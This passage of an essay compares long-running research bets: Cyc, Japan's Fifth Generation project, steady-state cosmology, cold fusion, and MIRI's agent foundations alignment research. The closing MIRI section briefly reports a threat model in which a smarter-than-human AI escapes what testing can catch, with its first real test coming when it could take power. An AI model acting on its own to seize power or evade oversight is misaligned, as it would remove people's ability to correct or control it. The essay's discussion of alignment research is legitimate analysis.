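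Other customers included the drug company Glaxo, which probably used Cyc to manage a thesaurus of technical terms, and the search engine Lycos, which used it until 2001 to interpret ambiguous searches. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) lists Goldman Sachs, the CIA and the Defense Department among Cyc's customers. Much of this work resembles what other companies do with expert systems and databases. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, a speaker from Cycorp said it was the last large expert-system company still in business.

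Cycorp, still based in Austin, has continued to operate since its founder's death. In late 2025 it was advertising "Machine Reasoning AI" for hospital operations and supply chains, and as a store of knowledge that other companies could build on. Cycorp does not claim in its product description that Cyc learns by reading.

### Turning English into logic

Turning Cyc's logic into English was fairly easy. A program with a word for each concept and some grammar rules can express the fact that dogs are a kind of mammal as "Dogs are mammals." This worked by about 2000, although the sentences were stiff. Reading requires translating English into logic, which Cyc never did well enough to learn without people checking its work.

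At times Cyc seemed close to its goal. In 1994 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that its grammar module could properly handle about 75% of the sentences in news stories from a typical issue of *USA Today*. They added that another module could usually work out a sentence's meaning if Cyc knew all the names in it. In 2006 Panton and colleagues described a system that searched for facts in text and used Cyc to check them. Human reviewers judged about half of its sentences correct. The two figures come from different tasks, so they are not evidence of either decline or much progress.

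Whether 50% is good enough depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose that a person needs time h to write an assertion by hand and time c to check one that the machine has drawn from text, and writes a new one whenever the machine's is wrong. If the machine is right a share a of the time, the average for each assertion is c + (1 − a)h. This is less than h only if

c < ah

If *a* is 50%, checking must take less than half as long as writing. That is difficult with simple facts, which a person can write almost as fast as they can check. It would be easy with the 80-minute rules, but those appear in hardly any text.

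Cycorp published only a few examples of sentences that Cyc could translate, including "Bill Clinton sleeps." Users of the terrorism database and the Cleveland Clinic system confirmed what they meant by choosing from a list. Pupils playing Cycorp's arithmetic game for schools could not type freely. These designs were sensible, but they left the hardest part of understanding language to the user.

ABBYY, a software company best known for turning scanned pages into text, had similar trouble. In the 1990s it began building a translation system around an interlingua, a representation of meaning that does not belong to any particular language. The program would work out what a Russian sentence meant, for example, and then express that meaning in English. Lenat intended CycL to represent meaning in the same way.

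ABBYY spent more than $80 million on the project. Meanwhile, Google was learning to translate from huge collections of text, using statistics about which words and phrases go together. By the early 2010s ABBYY saw that it could not compete, and it began using what it had built to analyse text instead.

Lenat had less reason than ABBYY to change course. Anyone who knew both languages could compare ABBYY's translation with Google's, which was free. Cycorp built a separate system for each client, who rarely had another company's version to compare it with.

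### Lenat's case against neural networks

Lenat thought that neural networks, like a machine made to read from scratch, start with too little knowledge to learn much. He called training a network on raw data an attempt to get a "free lunch". He also argued that networks match patterns without understanding them and cannot show the reasoning behind an answer, so people would be unwise to trust them with important decisions.

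In a 2017 column for Cognitive World, Lenat compared the 70 billion items of knowledge that Google said its search engine had with the 15 million in Cyc. Most of Cyc's items were general statements, such as the rule that if you own something, you own all its parts, rather than specific facts.

This was often a fair criticism of the systems of the time. In the 2000s, someone who asked Google whether the Space Needle was taller than the Eiffel Tower would get pages giving the height of each, but no comparison. Lenat pointed out that Cyc could answer the question.

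But some of his predictions about what statistical methods could not do have proved wrong. Lenat's 1995 article gives the example of a sentence in which Huck rests "his bare toes on the warm rough wooden sock". A spelling checker would miss the error, since "sock" is a real word. Lenat expected statistical methods to miss it too, because "sock" and "toes" often appear together, but thought Cyc could infer that the writer meant "dock". Language models now correct this kind of mistake easily, without a hand-written rule for it.

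Lenat's favourite test of understanding was working out what a pronoun refers to, as in the sentence about the police and the demonstrators. By 2019 a neural network could solve about 90% of a standard set of such problems. Cycorp has never published a score for Cyc on them.

These results are very hard to reconcile with Lenat's argument. If understanding English takes a great deal of common sense, then language models have learned common sense from text, which he thought they could not do. If English takes less common sense than he supposed, much of the reason for building Cyc disappears.

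Lenat had set a better test for his own approach in his 1991 paper with Feigenbaum. They wrote that researchers should prefer more elegant solutions, such as training a neural network "from scratch", and write the knowledge by hand only as those failed. In 1991 it was reasonable to think that they had failed, but once networks began to succeed, the same reasoning counted against Cyc. When Lenat addressed whether people would need Cyc or could get by with something simpler in 1995, he said, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically."

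By 2023 Lenat had partly changed his mind. He and Marcus acknowledged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood language better than Cyc did, and hoped that such models could translate English into CycL.

### How the project lasted

Cyc survived partly because it paid its way. MCC, the Texas consortium, supported it for the first ten years. After that, Cycorp lived on contracts, stayed out of debt and belonged almost entirely to its employees, so no outside investor could close it down. A hospital that wanted to search its records had no reason to care that Cyc was not reading yet, though a research funder might have asked why. In 2005 about half of Cycorp's revenue came from American government agencies. Lenat admitted then that perhaps only 50% of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

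Outsiders also had little to examine. Hiltzik (2001) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that after 17 years the public would be able to see Cyc that summer. This referred to OpenCyc, a free version that contained only part of the system. Cycorp released the last version in 2012 and stopped distributing it in 2017, explaining that people were mistaking the fragment for the whole. Most of Cyc's manuals and tutorials also disappeared from the web between about 2014 and 2016, which left outside researchers with even less to examine. Cycorp was turning to commercial work at the time, and a company has ordinary reasons to protect what it sells.

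Outsiders evaluated Cyc a few times. The writer of a June 2001 post in the mailing-list thread *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* says that an independent review from 1994 found that Cyc did not meet expectations. Finney (2001), in the same thread, quotes a newspaper account of a much better result. In July 1998, the Pentagon gave the teams behind Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of obscure data to program, followed by complicated questions about strategy. Cyc scored higher than all the others combined, "according to the company", and the Pentagon made it the core of a new research programme. If that is accurate, Cyc was well ahead of its competitors in 1998, but this does not show that it was close to learning by itself.

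The computer scientist Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are both sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Several organisations had carried out private ones. The next year, Davis suggested that the Cyc team choose its own task and show Cyc doing it well, as IBM had done when its program Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. That seems a generous test, since the team could have picked whatever Cyc did best, but no well-known demonstration followed.

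Some people who say they worked at Cycorp have described it on Hacker News, a discussion site. One wrote that programmers with deadlines coded answers by hand while Lenat believed that Cyc was deriving them from general principles. There was also a suspicion that simpler software would have served some clients better. Others enjoyed the intellectual atmosphere and said that the company had solved difficult problems in large-scale reasoning. These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, and outsiders cannot check them, but they fit Lenat's own account of how his staff built specialised modules by asking experts for their shortcuts.

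The original goal of Cyc's first stage was a program that could read, but by 2016 "doneness" meant that people had entered most of the general knowledge. A project can reach the later goal by continuing to hire people, even if the theory behind it is wrong.

### The defence of Cyc

Cycorp stayed in business for decades, with a staff of about 50 to 200, while many better-known AI companies disappeared. Lenat's defenders can fairly cite this, since customers would probably not have kept paying for something useless. But those customers were paying for help with their own problems, so their payments are weak evidence about common sense and machine learning.

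Another defence is that somebody had to try. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls Lenat the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram never managed to use Cyc but considered it "a magnificent experiment". This is a good argument for starting Cyc, because we learn much more about an idea from a large, serious attempt than from another small demonstration. It is a weaker argument for continuing so long with so little public testing, because other people learn most from an experiment when they can see the results.

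Ideas from Cyc also spread through people who left the project. Guha, one of its leaders until 1994, later helped develop RDF, a standard format for describing facts on the web, and Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to tell search engines what their pages are about. Like Cyc, both put knowledge in a form that machines can use, but they succeeded by using far simpler statements and giving up much of the expressive power that Lenat thought essential.

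Lenat and Marcus made the most ambitious case for Cyc's future in their 2023 paper, arguing that Cyc and language models have opposite strengths and would work better together. A language model could suggest new assertions and translate text into CycL. Cyc could then reject statements that contradict its existing assertions and supply the reasoning for those it accepts. Cyc's assertions, and the enormous number of conclusions that follow from them, could also help train models to be more accurate.

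This division of labour is sensible, but its weak point is translation. Cyc can check a model's statement only if the model has first translated it correctly into CycL. Cyc must also hold the relevant knowledge, and it may hold far less than the model on most subjects. An important improvement from adding Cyc would be the best result in the project's history, and researchers could test for one by comparing a model that has access to Cyc with the same model using ordinary databases, search and a calculator.

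In 2025 Vinay Chaudhri and a large group of other researchers proposed a new shared knowledge resource for AI and named Cyc as a forerunner. Many groups would contribute to it, following common conventions, and test it in practical applications. This would avoid Cycorp's secrecy and let people see whether the knowledge was useful. The proposal shows that Cyc's aim still has well-informed supporters. Whether they are right will depend on what such a resource can do that language models cannot do without it.

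### Do machine-checked proofs vindicate Cyc?

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a separate program checks every step. In some ways this looks like what Lenat wanted, since people can inspect the reasoning. Lean, like CycL, is very expressive, and mathematicians began its main shared library by writing definitions and theorems by hand.

But neural networks find these proofs. They learned mathematics from text and practice, without anyone first giving them a million rules about everyday life. They can also turn much mathematical English into formal logic, which is close to the translation Cyc never mastered. The proofs do support Lenat's view that explicit logic makes reasoning easier to trust, but that view was never very unpopular. Chip designers were already using logic to check their work in the 1990s.

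Mathematics also suits this method unusually well. Once people agree on the definitions and axioms, a proof checker can verify that a theorem follows from them without exception. A rule like "People love their children" has exceptions, and no program can verify it from its logical form. A system could reason from such rules without making a logical error and still be wrong about a particular family.

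So machine-checked proofs vindicate logic as a tool, but Lenat's main claim was that people would have to write down a great deal of common sense before machines could learn the rest by reading. Machines learned to read without that step, so he was wrong about the order, even if engineers eventually find that a language model works better with Cyc attached.

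## The Fifth Generation, steady-state cosmology and cold fusion

Nobody ever set a date by which Cyc had to succeed or stop. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began two years before Cyc and also bet on logic, had much more money and a ten-year limit. Two failures in physics lasted longer. Steady-state cosmology lost to the evidence in the 1960s, but its most famous supporter was still revising it in 2000. Cold fusion lost most of its credibility within months of its announcement in 1989, but its supporters still hold workshops. The Fifth Generation, steady-state cosmology and cold fusion all left useful things behind, such as trained people and better measurements, which are easy to mistake for evidence that their supporters were right.

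### Japan's bet on parallel logic

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a research institute called ICOT to develop a new kind of computer. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro wrote about the plan at the time and evaluated it ten years later. According to Shapiro (1992), the ultimate goal was hardware and software for the main applications of the next decade, which the planners expected to be "Knowledge Information Processing". They also hoped to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

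The technical bet was on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for a way to derive an answer. In Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, one rule might be

grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

This means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ada's grandparents, the computer looks for people who satisfy both conditions, and goes back to try someone else when a guess fails. The rule leaves much of the order of the work unspecified, so many processors could in principle share the work. Some could try different rules for the same question while others check different conditions of one rule. ICOT's planners believed that this made logic the right foundation for large parallel computers and the AI programs that would run on them.

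The Fifth Generation project received ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) in investment and had a staff of around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The investment was about twice the estimated cost of Cyc over forty years.

The engineers built roughly what they had promised. ICOT and its partner companies produced Prolog workstations and then a series of parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors. They also wrote an operating system and demonstration programs for tasks such as circuit design and legal reasoning.

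Combining logic with parallelism was harder than it had looked, because Prolog often has to undo a failed guess and hundreds of processors may already have used the result. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the project changed languages after Shapiro visited ICOT and developed a parallel relative of Prolog. The new languages used committed choice. Each rule begins with a test called a guard, and the computer runs the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the others. If that rule later fails, the program cannot go back, so it may miss an answer that exists. The project kept logic's notation but gave up much of the automatic reasoning that had made logic attractive, and programmers who wanted a full search had to write it themselves.

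### Ordinary processors and a fixed term

ICOT's machines also had to compete with ordinary computers. Designing special hardware takes years, and ICOT could spread the cost over only a few machines. Makers of ordinary microprocessors sold millions and could pay for constant improvement. From the mid-1980s, their chips became roughly 50% faster every year. If a special machine starts out k times faster, its lead therefore lasts about

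ln k / ln 1.5 years

A tenfold lead lasts less than six years, and a hundredfold lead lasts just over eleven. Some of that time passes while engineers are still building the machine.

Software for ordinary machines was improving too. Carl Hewitt, a long-standing critic of logic programming, writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that compilers based on work for Simula, an older and more conventional language, far outperformed ICOT's. (A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor.) He adds that ICOT had trouble letting several programs safely read and change the same data, a standard problem in parallel computing. Hewitt had a rival approach to parallel programming, so he is not a neutral source, but his criticism fits the outcome, since ICOT's machines never became an important commercial product.

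The project ended because its time ran out. In June 1992 MITI heard from a group of invited evaluators, many of them logic programmers. Bibel praised the demonstration that logic could be a uniform and efficient framework for designing machines and software together (*Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, 1992). Tick acknowledged having an "insider's view" after a year at ICOT on a visitor's grant (*ICOT Evaluation Report*, 1992). Shapiro compared the evaluation workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two ministry officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT open.

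MITI gave the project one more year to finish and evaluate its work, and closed it in March 1993. A smaller follow-up project then adapted ICOT's main language to run on ordinary computers. An open-ended project with the same friendly evaluators could easily have lasted until 2005.

Logic programmers carried on in universities and small companies, and people still use Prolog. Parallel computing has done much better, since today's AI systems run on chips that perform thousands of operations at once. But those chips mostly multiply large tables of numbers for neural networks. The Fifth Generation's main claim, that logic programming would be the basis of parallel machines and AI, has not come true.

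*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with training a generation of researchers in subjects that Japan had previously covered less well. This was a real benefit, but scholarships would have been much cheaper. Dividing the budget by 100 engineers gives more than $4 million each, though this overstates the price of the training because the money also paid for machines and company research. The project also prompted other countries to found institutes, including the Swedish Institute of Computer Science and the Texas consortium that first paid for Cyc. They did so more out of fear of the project than because of its results.

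### A universe without a beginning

Steady-state cosmology cost very little by comparison. Fred Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, who worked together at Cambridge, proposed it in 1948. They accepted that the universe is expanding but denied that it had a beginning. In their theory, new matter forms everywhere as old galaxies move apart, so the universe always looks much the same.

Steady-state theorists had a good reason to look for an alternative to a universe with a beginning. *Testing General Relativity on the Largest Scales in the Years 1915-1955* (2022) explains that the simplest models of a changing universe gave a puzzling figure for how long it had been expanding. With the measurements of the 1940s, the figure was about two billion years, but geologists had already found older rocks. A universe with no beginning avoids this problem. Astronomers removed much of the conflict in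 the 1950s, when they found that galaxies were farther away than they had thought.

The amount of new matter the theory needs is easy to work out. Let H be the rate of expansion. Each of a region's three dimensions grows at the rate H, so its volume V grows at the rate 3HV. To keep the density at ρ, matter must appear at a rate of

3Hρ per unit of volume

Steady-state cosmology holds that matter is continually created. *Quasi-Steady-State and Related Cosmological Models* (Kragh, 2012) gives the rate as three hydrogen atoms per cubic metre every million years. This is too slow to observe, so critics who called continual creation implausible could not rule it out by looking for it.

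Astronomers could test other consequences of the steady-state theory because light from distant galaxies shows them as they were long ago. If the universe never changes on average, those galaxies should look much like nearby ones. Kragh says that critics expected to dispose of the theory quickly, but that it did remarkably well in its early tests.

### Counting radio sources

The first serious trouble came from Martin Ryle's group of radio astronomers, also at Cambridge. They counted how many radio sources in the sky were brighter than a given level S. Suppose that sources of equal power fill space evenly. Brightness falls with the square of the distance r, so every source brighter than S lies within a distance proportional to S^(−1/2). The number of these sources depends on the volume of that sphere:

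N ∝ r³ ∝ S^(−3/2)

A mix of sources with different powers follows the same rule, because the sources at each level of power follow it separately. A plot of the logarithm of N against the logarithm of S is therefore a line with a slope of −1.5. Expansion makes distant sources fainter, so the line for a steady-state universe should be less steep. A steeper line would mean that sources were more common or more powerful in the past.

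| Slope | Where it comes from | How many times more sources appear at a tenth of the brightness |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | Even distribution without expansion, the steepest line a steady-state universe allows | 32 |
| −3 | Ryle's result in 1955 | 1,000 |
| −1.8 | Settled value in 1968 | 63 |

Ryle announced in 1955 that his counts of radio sources contradicted the steady-state theory. He was right that the theory was wrong, but his counts were badly wrong too. According to *Star formation across cosmic time with radio surveys* (2018), faint sources had blended together and looked like brighter ones. Hoyle and his colleagues were right not to abandon their theory over that result.

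By 1961 the data were much better. *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014) notes that a group in Sydney confirmed the new counts. *The Cavendish Computors* (2022) describes another paper from that year, in which Ryle and a colleague found no difference in the density of distant sources across the sky. This made it harder to blame the excess of faint sources on an unusual region nearby. But Ryle had already announced a refutation of the steady-state theory that turned out to rest on bad data, which must have made it easier for the theory's supporters to dismiss the good data.

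Quasars, extremely bright objects, many of them strong radio sources, supplied further evidence. Astronomers worked out their distances in the 1960s, and *Cosmologists in the dark* (2009) says that these distances left no doubt that strong radio sources had been more common in the past.

In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint microwave radiation coming equally from every direction. A universe that began hot and dense should contain such radiation, left over from when it was about 380,000 years old and 3,000 degrees. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted it in 1948, though nobody paid much attention. The steady-state theory had no natural explanation for the radiation, and Kragh writes that the discovery killed "an already dying theory".

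### Hoyle's revisions

Hoyle was one of the leading astrophysicists of the century, and he had been right against expert opinion before. In 1953 he argued that the carbon nucleus must have a particular energy state, because stars could not make enough carbon without it. Nuclear physicists at Caltech were sceptical, but they looked for the state and found it very close to the energy he had predicted. Four years later he and three colleagues published a famous account of how stars make most of the chemical elements.

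He kept working on cosmology after 1965. The table, based on Kragh's history, shows how much of the theory he and his colleagues changed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Hoyle allows the rate of expansion to vary over time |
| A few years later | With Jayant Narlikar, he drops the principle that the universe looks the same at all times |
| 1966 | Matter forms around very massive objects instead of evenly through space |
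| Mid-1970s | The microwaves are starlight that tiny grains of dust have absorbed and given out again; graphite needles come first, iron ones later |
| 1993 | With Narlikar and Geoffrey Burbidge, he proposes that the universe grows and shrinks in cycles while slowly expanding overall |

In the 1993 model, which they called quasi-steady-state cosmology, the size of the universe follows

R(t) = e^(t/P) [1 + α cos(2πt/Q)]

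The cycle, Q, lasts 40 billion years, and P, which sets the long-term growth, is 800 billion years. With α set at 0.75, the universe is seven times larger (1.75/0.25) at its widest than at its smallest within a cycle, and its density changes by a factor of more than 300. Such a universe can look very different at different times, as the radio counts require. The model still has no beginning, but it gives up the original theory's claim that the universe always looks the same on large scales, which made that theory so easy to test.

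Hoyle's group claimed that the model could match the radio counts, the amount of helium in the universe and the measurements of distant exploding stars. The astronomer Edward Wright replied that the radio counts still ruled it out. Narlikar and Burbidge complained that observers who favoured their theory never got time on the Hubble Space Telescope, and Kragh agrees that social factors contributed to the lack of interest. But in 2001 Narlikar and T. Padmanabhan admitted that the model needed to make clear predictions instead of explaining results already known. Hoyle died that year, and a small group around Narlikar continued the work.

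The original steady-state theory correctly implied that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, while most of its rivals implied that it was slowing down. Astronomers discovered the acceleration in 1998, though it was smaller than the theory required. A false theory can still make a correct prediction, and this one is not evidence that the universe never changes.

The steady-state theory was also useful to its opponents. *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* credits it with leading researchers to compare its sharp predictions with new observations. Feyerabend hoped for this kind of help from rival theories, including false ones. Hoyle's work on the origin of the elements is less clearly a by-product of the theory. The theory gave him a strong reason to study the subject, because a universe with no hot beginning has to make its elements in stars, but he had already published on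 it in 1946, two years before the theory appeared.

Most of these benefits came before 1965. Scientists outside Hoyle's group seldom cited the 1993 model, and they could learn less from testing it because the group could adjust it to fit so many results.

### Cold fusion in 1989

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons said at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, in a tabletop device. The device passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. Fleischmann and Pons reported more heat than they thought chemistry could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

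Fleischmann was a distinguished electrochemist who had worked with palladium and deuterium for decades, so people had reason to listen. But nuclei repel each other strongly and normally fuse only when they collide at high speed. When two deuterium nuclei do fuse, they release about 3.65 million electronvolts on average, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and about half of these reactions produce a neutron. One watt of heat would therefore require 1.7 trillion reactions a second and give off more than 800 billion neutrons a second. Without shielding, someone a metre away would receive a fatal dose within an hour, yet nobody in the laboratory fell ill.

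Many groups tried to reproduce the heat, and most failed. On 1 May, at a physics meeting in Baltimore, a team from Caltech presented what many physicists took to be the decisive case against cold fusion. The chemist Nathan Lewis argued that hot spots in the cell could distort the temperature readings, that the cell might store energy chemically and release it later, and that Fleischmann and Pons had not done enough control experiments. In November a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and advised against any special funding, though it was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments.

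Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, defend the field against this verdict. They point out that most of the failed attempts were not true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had published so few details. The pair said that only 10–20% of their palladium electrodes produced heat, but a well-known negative experiment at MIT tested just one. This is a good reason to discount any single failure. To bring its chance of seeing no effect below 5%, a laboratory would have to test 29 electrodes if 10% of them work, or 14 if 20% do.

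The objection is weaker as a defence of the claim itself. Fleischmann and Pons had to explain how to produce the effect, and occasional mistakes in measuring heat would also look like an effect that appears now and then for unknown reasons. The physicist Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the panel, threatened to resign unless its report included a more cautious introduction. According to that introduction, believers could discount any careful experiment that found nothing "as merely not working for unknown reasons".

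Messinger and colleagues also argue that, because cheap, clean energy would be so valuable, the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that the effect did not exist. They call this rule "Big Bang, Low Bar". It is a reasonable argument for testing the claim, which the panel roughly allowed for by supporting modest experiments. But using the rule to decide when to stop would favour whoever promised the most.

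### How the field survived

The state of Utah put about $5 million into a cold fusion institute, which closed in 1991. Fleischmann and Pons moved to a laboratory in France, funded by Toyota, which closed in 1998. Other researchers kept working on cold fusion. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides, described a 1993 conference in Hawaii as the meeting of "a pariah field". Journals hardly ever peer-reviewed the field's papers. Its members felt under siege and rarely criticised one another, which allowed cranks to flourish.

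At that conference, researchers reported that excess heat appeared only when the palladium held at least 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms. This was progress of a sort, since other people could test that condition, but believers could also use it to dismiss earlier failures.

Although the field was isolated, some outsiders saw value in the evidence. When the Department of Energy reviewed it again in 2004, a third of the eighteen reviewers were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were occurring. Private investors and a few governments funded more work. Clean Planet, a Japanese company founded in 2012, won about $6.8 million from Tokyo's government in 2025. The programme for SFSNMC's *17th International Workshop on Anomalies in Hydrogen Loaded Metals* (2026) shows researchers still meeting in Bergamo, Italy, 37 years after the press conference.

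### Google's retest

In 2015 Google began paying for an unusually fair retest of cold fusion. According to *Google funds cold fusion research*, the company spent about $10 million. Around 30 researchers took part, at institutions including MIT, the University of British Columbia, the University of Maryland and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The chemist Curtis Berlinguette, one of the leaders, writes in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that they kept a low profile and planned to publish only after criticising one another's results.

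They worked on three main kinds of experiment:

- **Loading palladium.** They tried to pack the metal with as much deuterium as supporters said the effect needed, and built instruments to measure any heat.
- **Heating metal powders in hydrogen.** Some supporters had reported excess heat from this newer method. The team ran about 400 tests.
- **Firing deuterium at palladium.** They used pulses of plasma, a gas of charged particles, and looked for the products of fusion.

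Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, reported no evidence of the effect claimed in 1989. The powders they tested produced no excess heat. Their plasma experiments did produce some fusion, as happens when fast deuterium hits a target containing more deuterium, but at low energies they yielded over 100 times as many neutrons as the simplest theory predicts.

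The loading experiments were less conclusive. Berlinguette told Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that very highly loaded palladium is hard to keep stable for long enough to measure. The team therefore said that continued scepticism was justified but that nobody had yet properly tested the conditions supporters describe. Messinger and colleagues say that these experiments were not replications either, because the original instructions were still missing. That is true, but the fact that a sympathetic and well-funded team could find no recipe to follow after thirty years counts against cold fusion.

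The US energy research agency ARPA-E then tried to settle the matter by giving $10 million to eight projects, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). The agency encouraged them to look for radiation, because small errors in measuring heat had caused many arguments.

### Fusion in metals in 2025 and 2026

Berlinguette's group reported a positive result in 2025, though for a different claim. Its machine fires deuterium ions into one side of a piece of palladium, which causes fusion. When the group also used an electric current to push deuterium in from the other side, the number of neutrons rose by 15%. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) puts the energy produced at less than a ten-billionth of the energy used.

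A stranger result came in July 2026. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, fired deuterium at thin sheets of palladium and titanium at much lower energies. At these energies nuclei fuse only by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets particles pass through a barrier they lack the energy to climb. For two bare deuterium nuclei, the chance of getting through is roughly

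exp(−31.4/√E)

where E is the energy of the collision in thousands of electronvolts (keV). Between the highest energy in the experiment, 6.5 keV, and the lowest, 0.25 keV, this falls by a factor of about 10²². Electrons in a metal partly hide the charges of the nuclei from each other, which has much the same effect as raising E. The results above about 2.5 keV fitted this explanation. But below 2 keV the amount of fusion stopped falling. At the lowest energy there was at least 10¹⁸ times as much as theory predicts for bare nuclei.

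That number is so large partly because the predicted rate is so close to zero. The levelling-off is still a surprise, and the researchers do not know what causes it. They suggest that defects near the surface of the metal may trap deuterium or strengthen the effect of the electrons. At the lowest energies, protons are the only evidence of fusion, because the neutron measurements confirmed it only at higher energies. Another laboratory needs to repeat the experiment.

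Neither experiment revives the claim of 1989.

| | Claim of 1989 | Result of 2025 | Result of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the fusion | Electric current in heavy water | Fast deuterium ions | Slower deuterium ions |
| What the current does | Causes the fusion | Adds 15% | Adds to the fusion, but causes none that the detectors can find on its own |
| Main evidence | Heat | Neutrons | Protons, with neutrons at higher energies |
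| Useful energy | More out than in | Less than a ten-billionth of the energy used | None, and the authors say such fusion is not presently relevant to energy production |

The 2026 experiment included something close to the original set-up. When Karahadian and colleagues turned off the beam and left the current on, their detectors recorded nothing above the normal background. They were not measuring heat, so they did not test the idea that fusion can produce heat without the usual particles. Even the slowest ions in their beam had about 10,000 times the typical energy of particles at room temperature, so a surprising result with a beam is no reason to expect fusion without one.

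The new work does support the more modest idea that the metal around deuterium can greatly change how often the deuterium fuses. Physicists had reported smaller effects of this kind for decades. Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion, materials matter* (2026) suggests that the research might lead to compact neutron sources for scanning cargo or medicine.

Messinger and colleagues conclude that the early critics very probably discarded some interesting science. They may be right, though Messinger and Metzler belong to a team that ARPA-E funds. The ridicule of 1989 made it risky to study deuterium in metals. But this criticism concerns how scientists treated a subject, and it would be just as fair if Fleischmann and Pons had measured their heat wrongly. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, calls Berlinguette's team "vindicated", but he is referring to their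 claim that studying hydrogen in palladium could lead to new science whether or not cold fusion was real.

### What by-products are worth

By 2019, according to the University of Maryland's *Scientists revisit cold case of cold fusion*, Google's programme had produced nine peer-reviewed papers and three preprints. It also brought together people who went on to later experiments. Jeremy Munday and Thomas Schenkel, who helped lead the programme, co-wrote the 2026 paper. The programme cost a little over $1 million per peer-reviewed paper, and its results were good for a project that did not find what it was looking for.

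Nearly any project that employs able people for several years will produce something useful. These by-products justify the project only to the extent that they are worth more than what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere. Supporters usually report the value of the by-products and leave out the value of the alternative, which is much harder to estimate. In the Fifth Generation's case, the alternative would include what a hundred engineers could have produced in ten years of work on ordinary parallel computers.

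As with Cyc, secrecy also limits what a failed programme leaves behind. Google's team published its methods along with its negative results, so other laboratories could use them. Messinger and colleagues complain that many cold fusion researchers and companies work in secret because they hope to make a fortune. If they are wrong, they will leave very little that others can use.

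## MIRI's mathematical alignment research, 2013 to 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, was the main center of agent foundations research for about a decade, but gave up that work in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky soon decided that such an AI would not be good simply because it was intelligent, and from 2013 MIRI concentrated on mathematics meant to make it safe. Its leaders publicly explained their later changes of direction but kept much of the research secret.

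### Why MIRI wanted theory first

MIRI announced its plan, with six supporting papers, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), and named it "Agent Foundations" in 2016. The plan's central argument is that if a system is much smarter than people, engineers cannot make it safe by testing it and fixing whatever goes wrong.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a program that used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this. A very capable AI would have many more such options, and one bad surprise could be catastrophic. Soares and Fallenstein therefore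 call testing "insufficient, even if the testing is extensive", and also want a formal explanation of why the system should behave well.

Part of that explanation has to wait until the system exists, but researchers can already try to state exactly what problem it should solve. Chess shows why that helps. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description makes clear what a practical chess program is approximating. MIRI wanted a similar description for reasoning and goals in general.

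MIRI looked for problems that researchers could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if they had unlimited computing power. It also preferred problems that few others were studying, so its agenda was bound to be unfashionable at first. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out of the agenda, partly because it already had an active research community.

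Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, still held much of this view in 2023. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he calls the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds. A commenter replied by discussing the Wright brothers, whom people sometimes cite as a model for AI developers because they solved steering before they added an engine. The commenter pointed out that the brothers did this by building better and better gliders, found that much of the published data was wrong, and solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on.

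The commenter is right that theory often comes out of experiment. The glider comparison is weaker on the point MIRI cared about most, since a glider crash endangers the pilot and not everyone else. But Soares admits that a theory of minds has a similar weakness, because its first real test would come when an AI could take power, and new theories seldom work perfectly the first time.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

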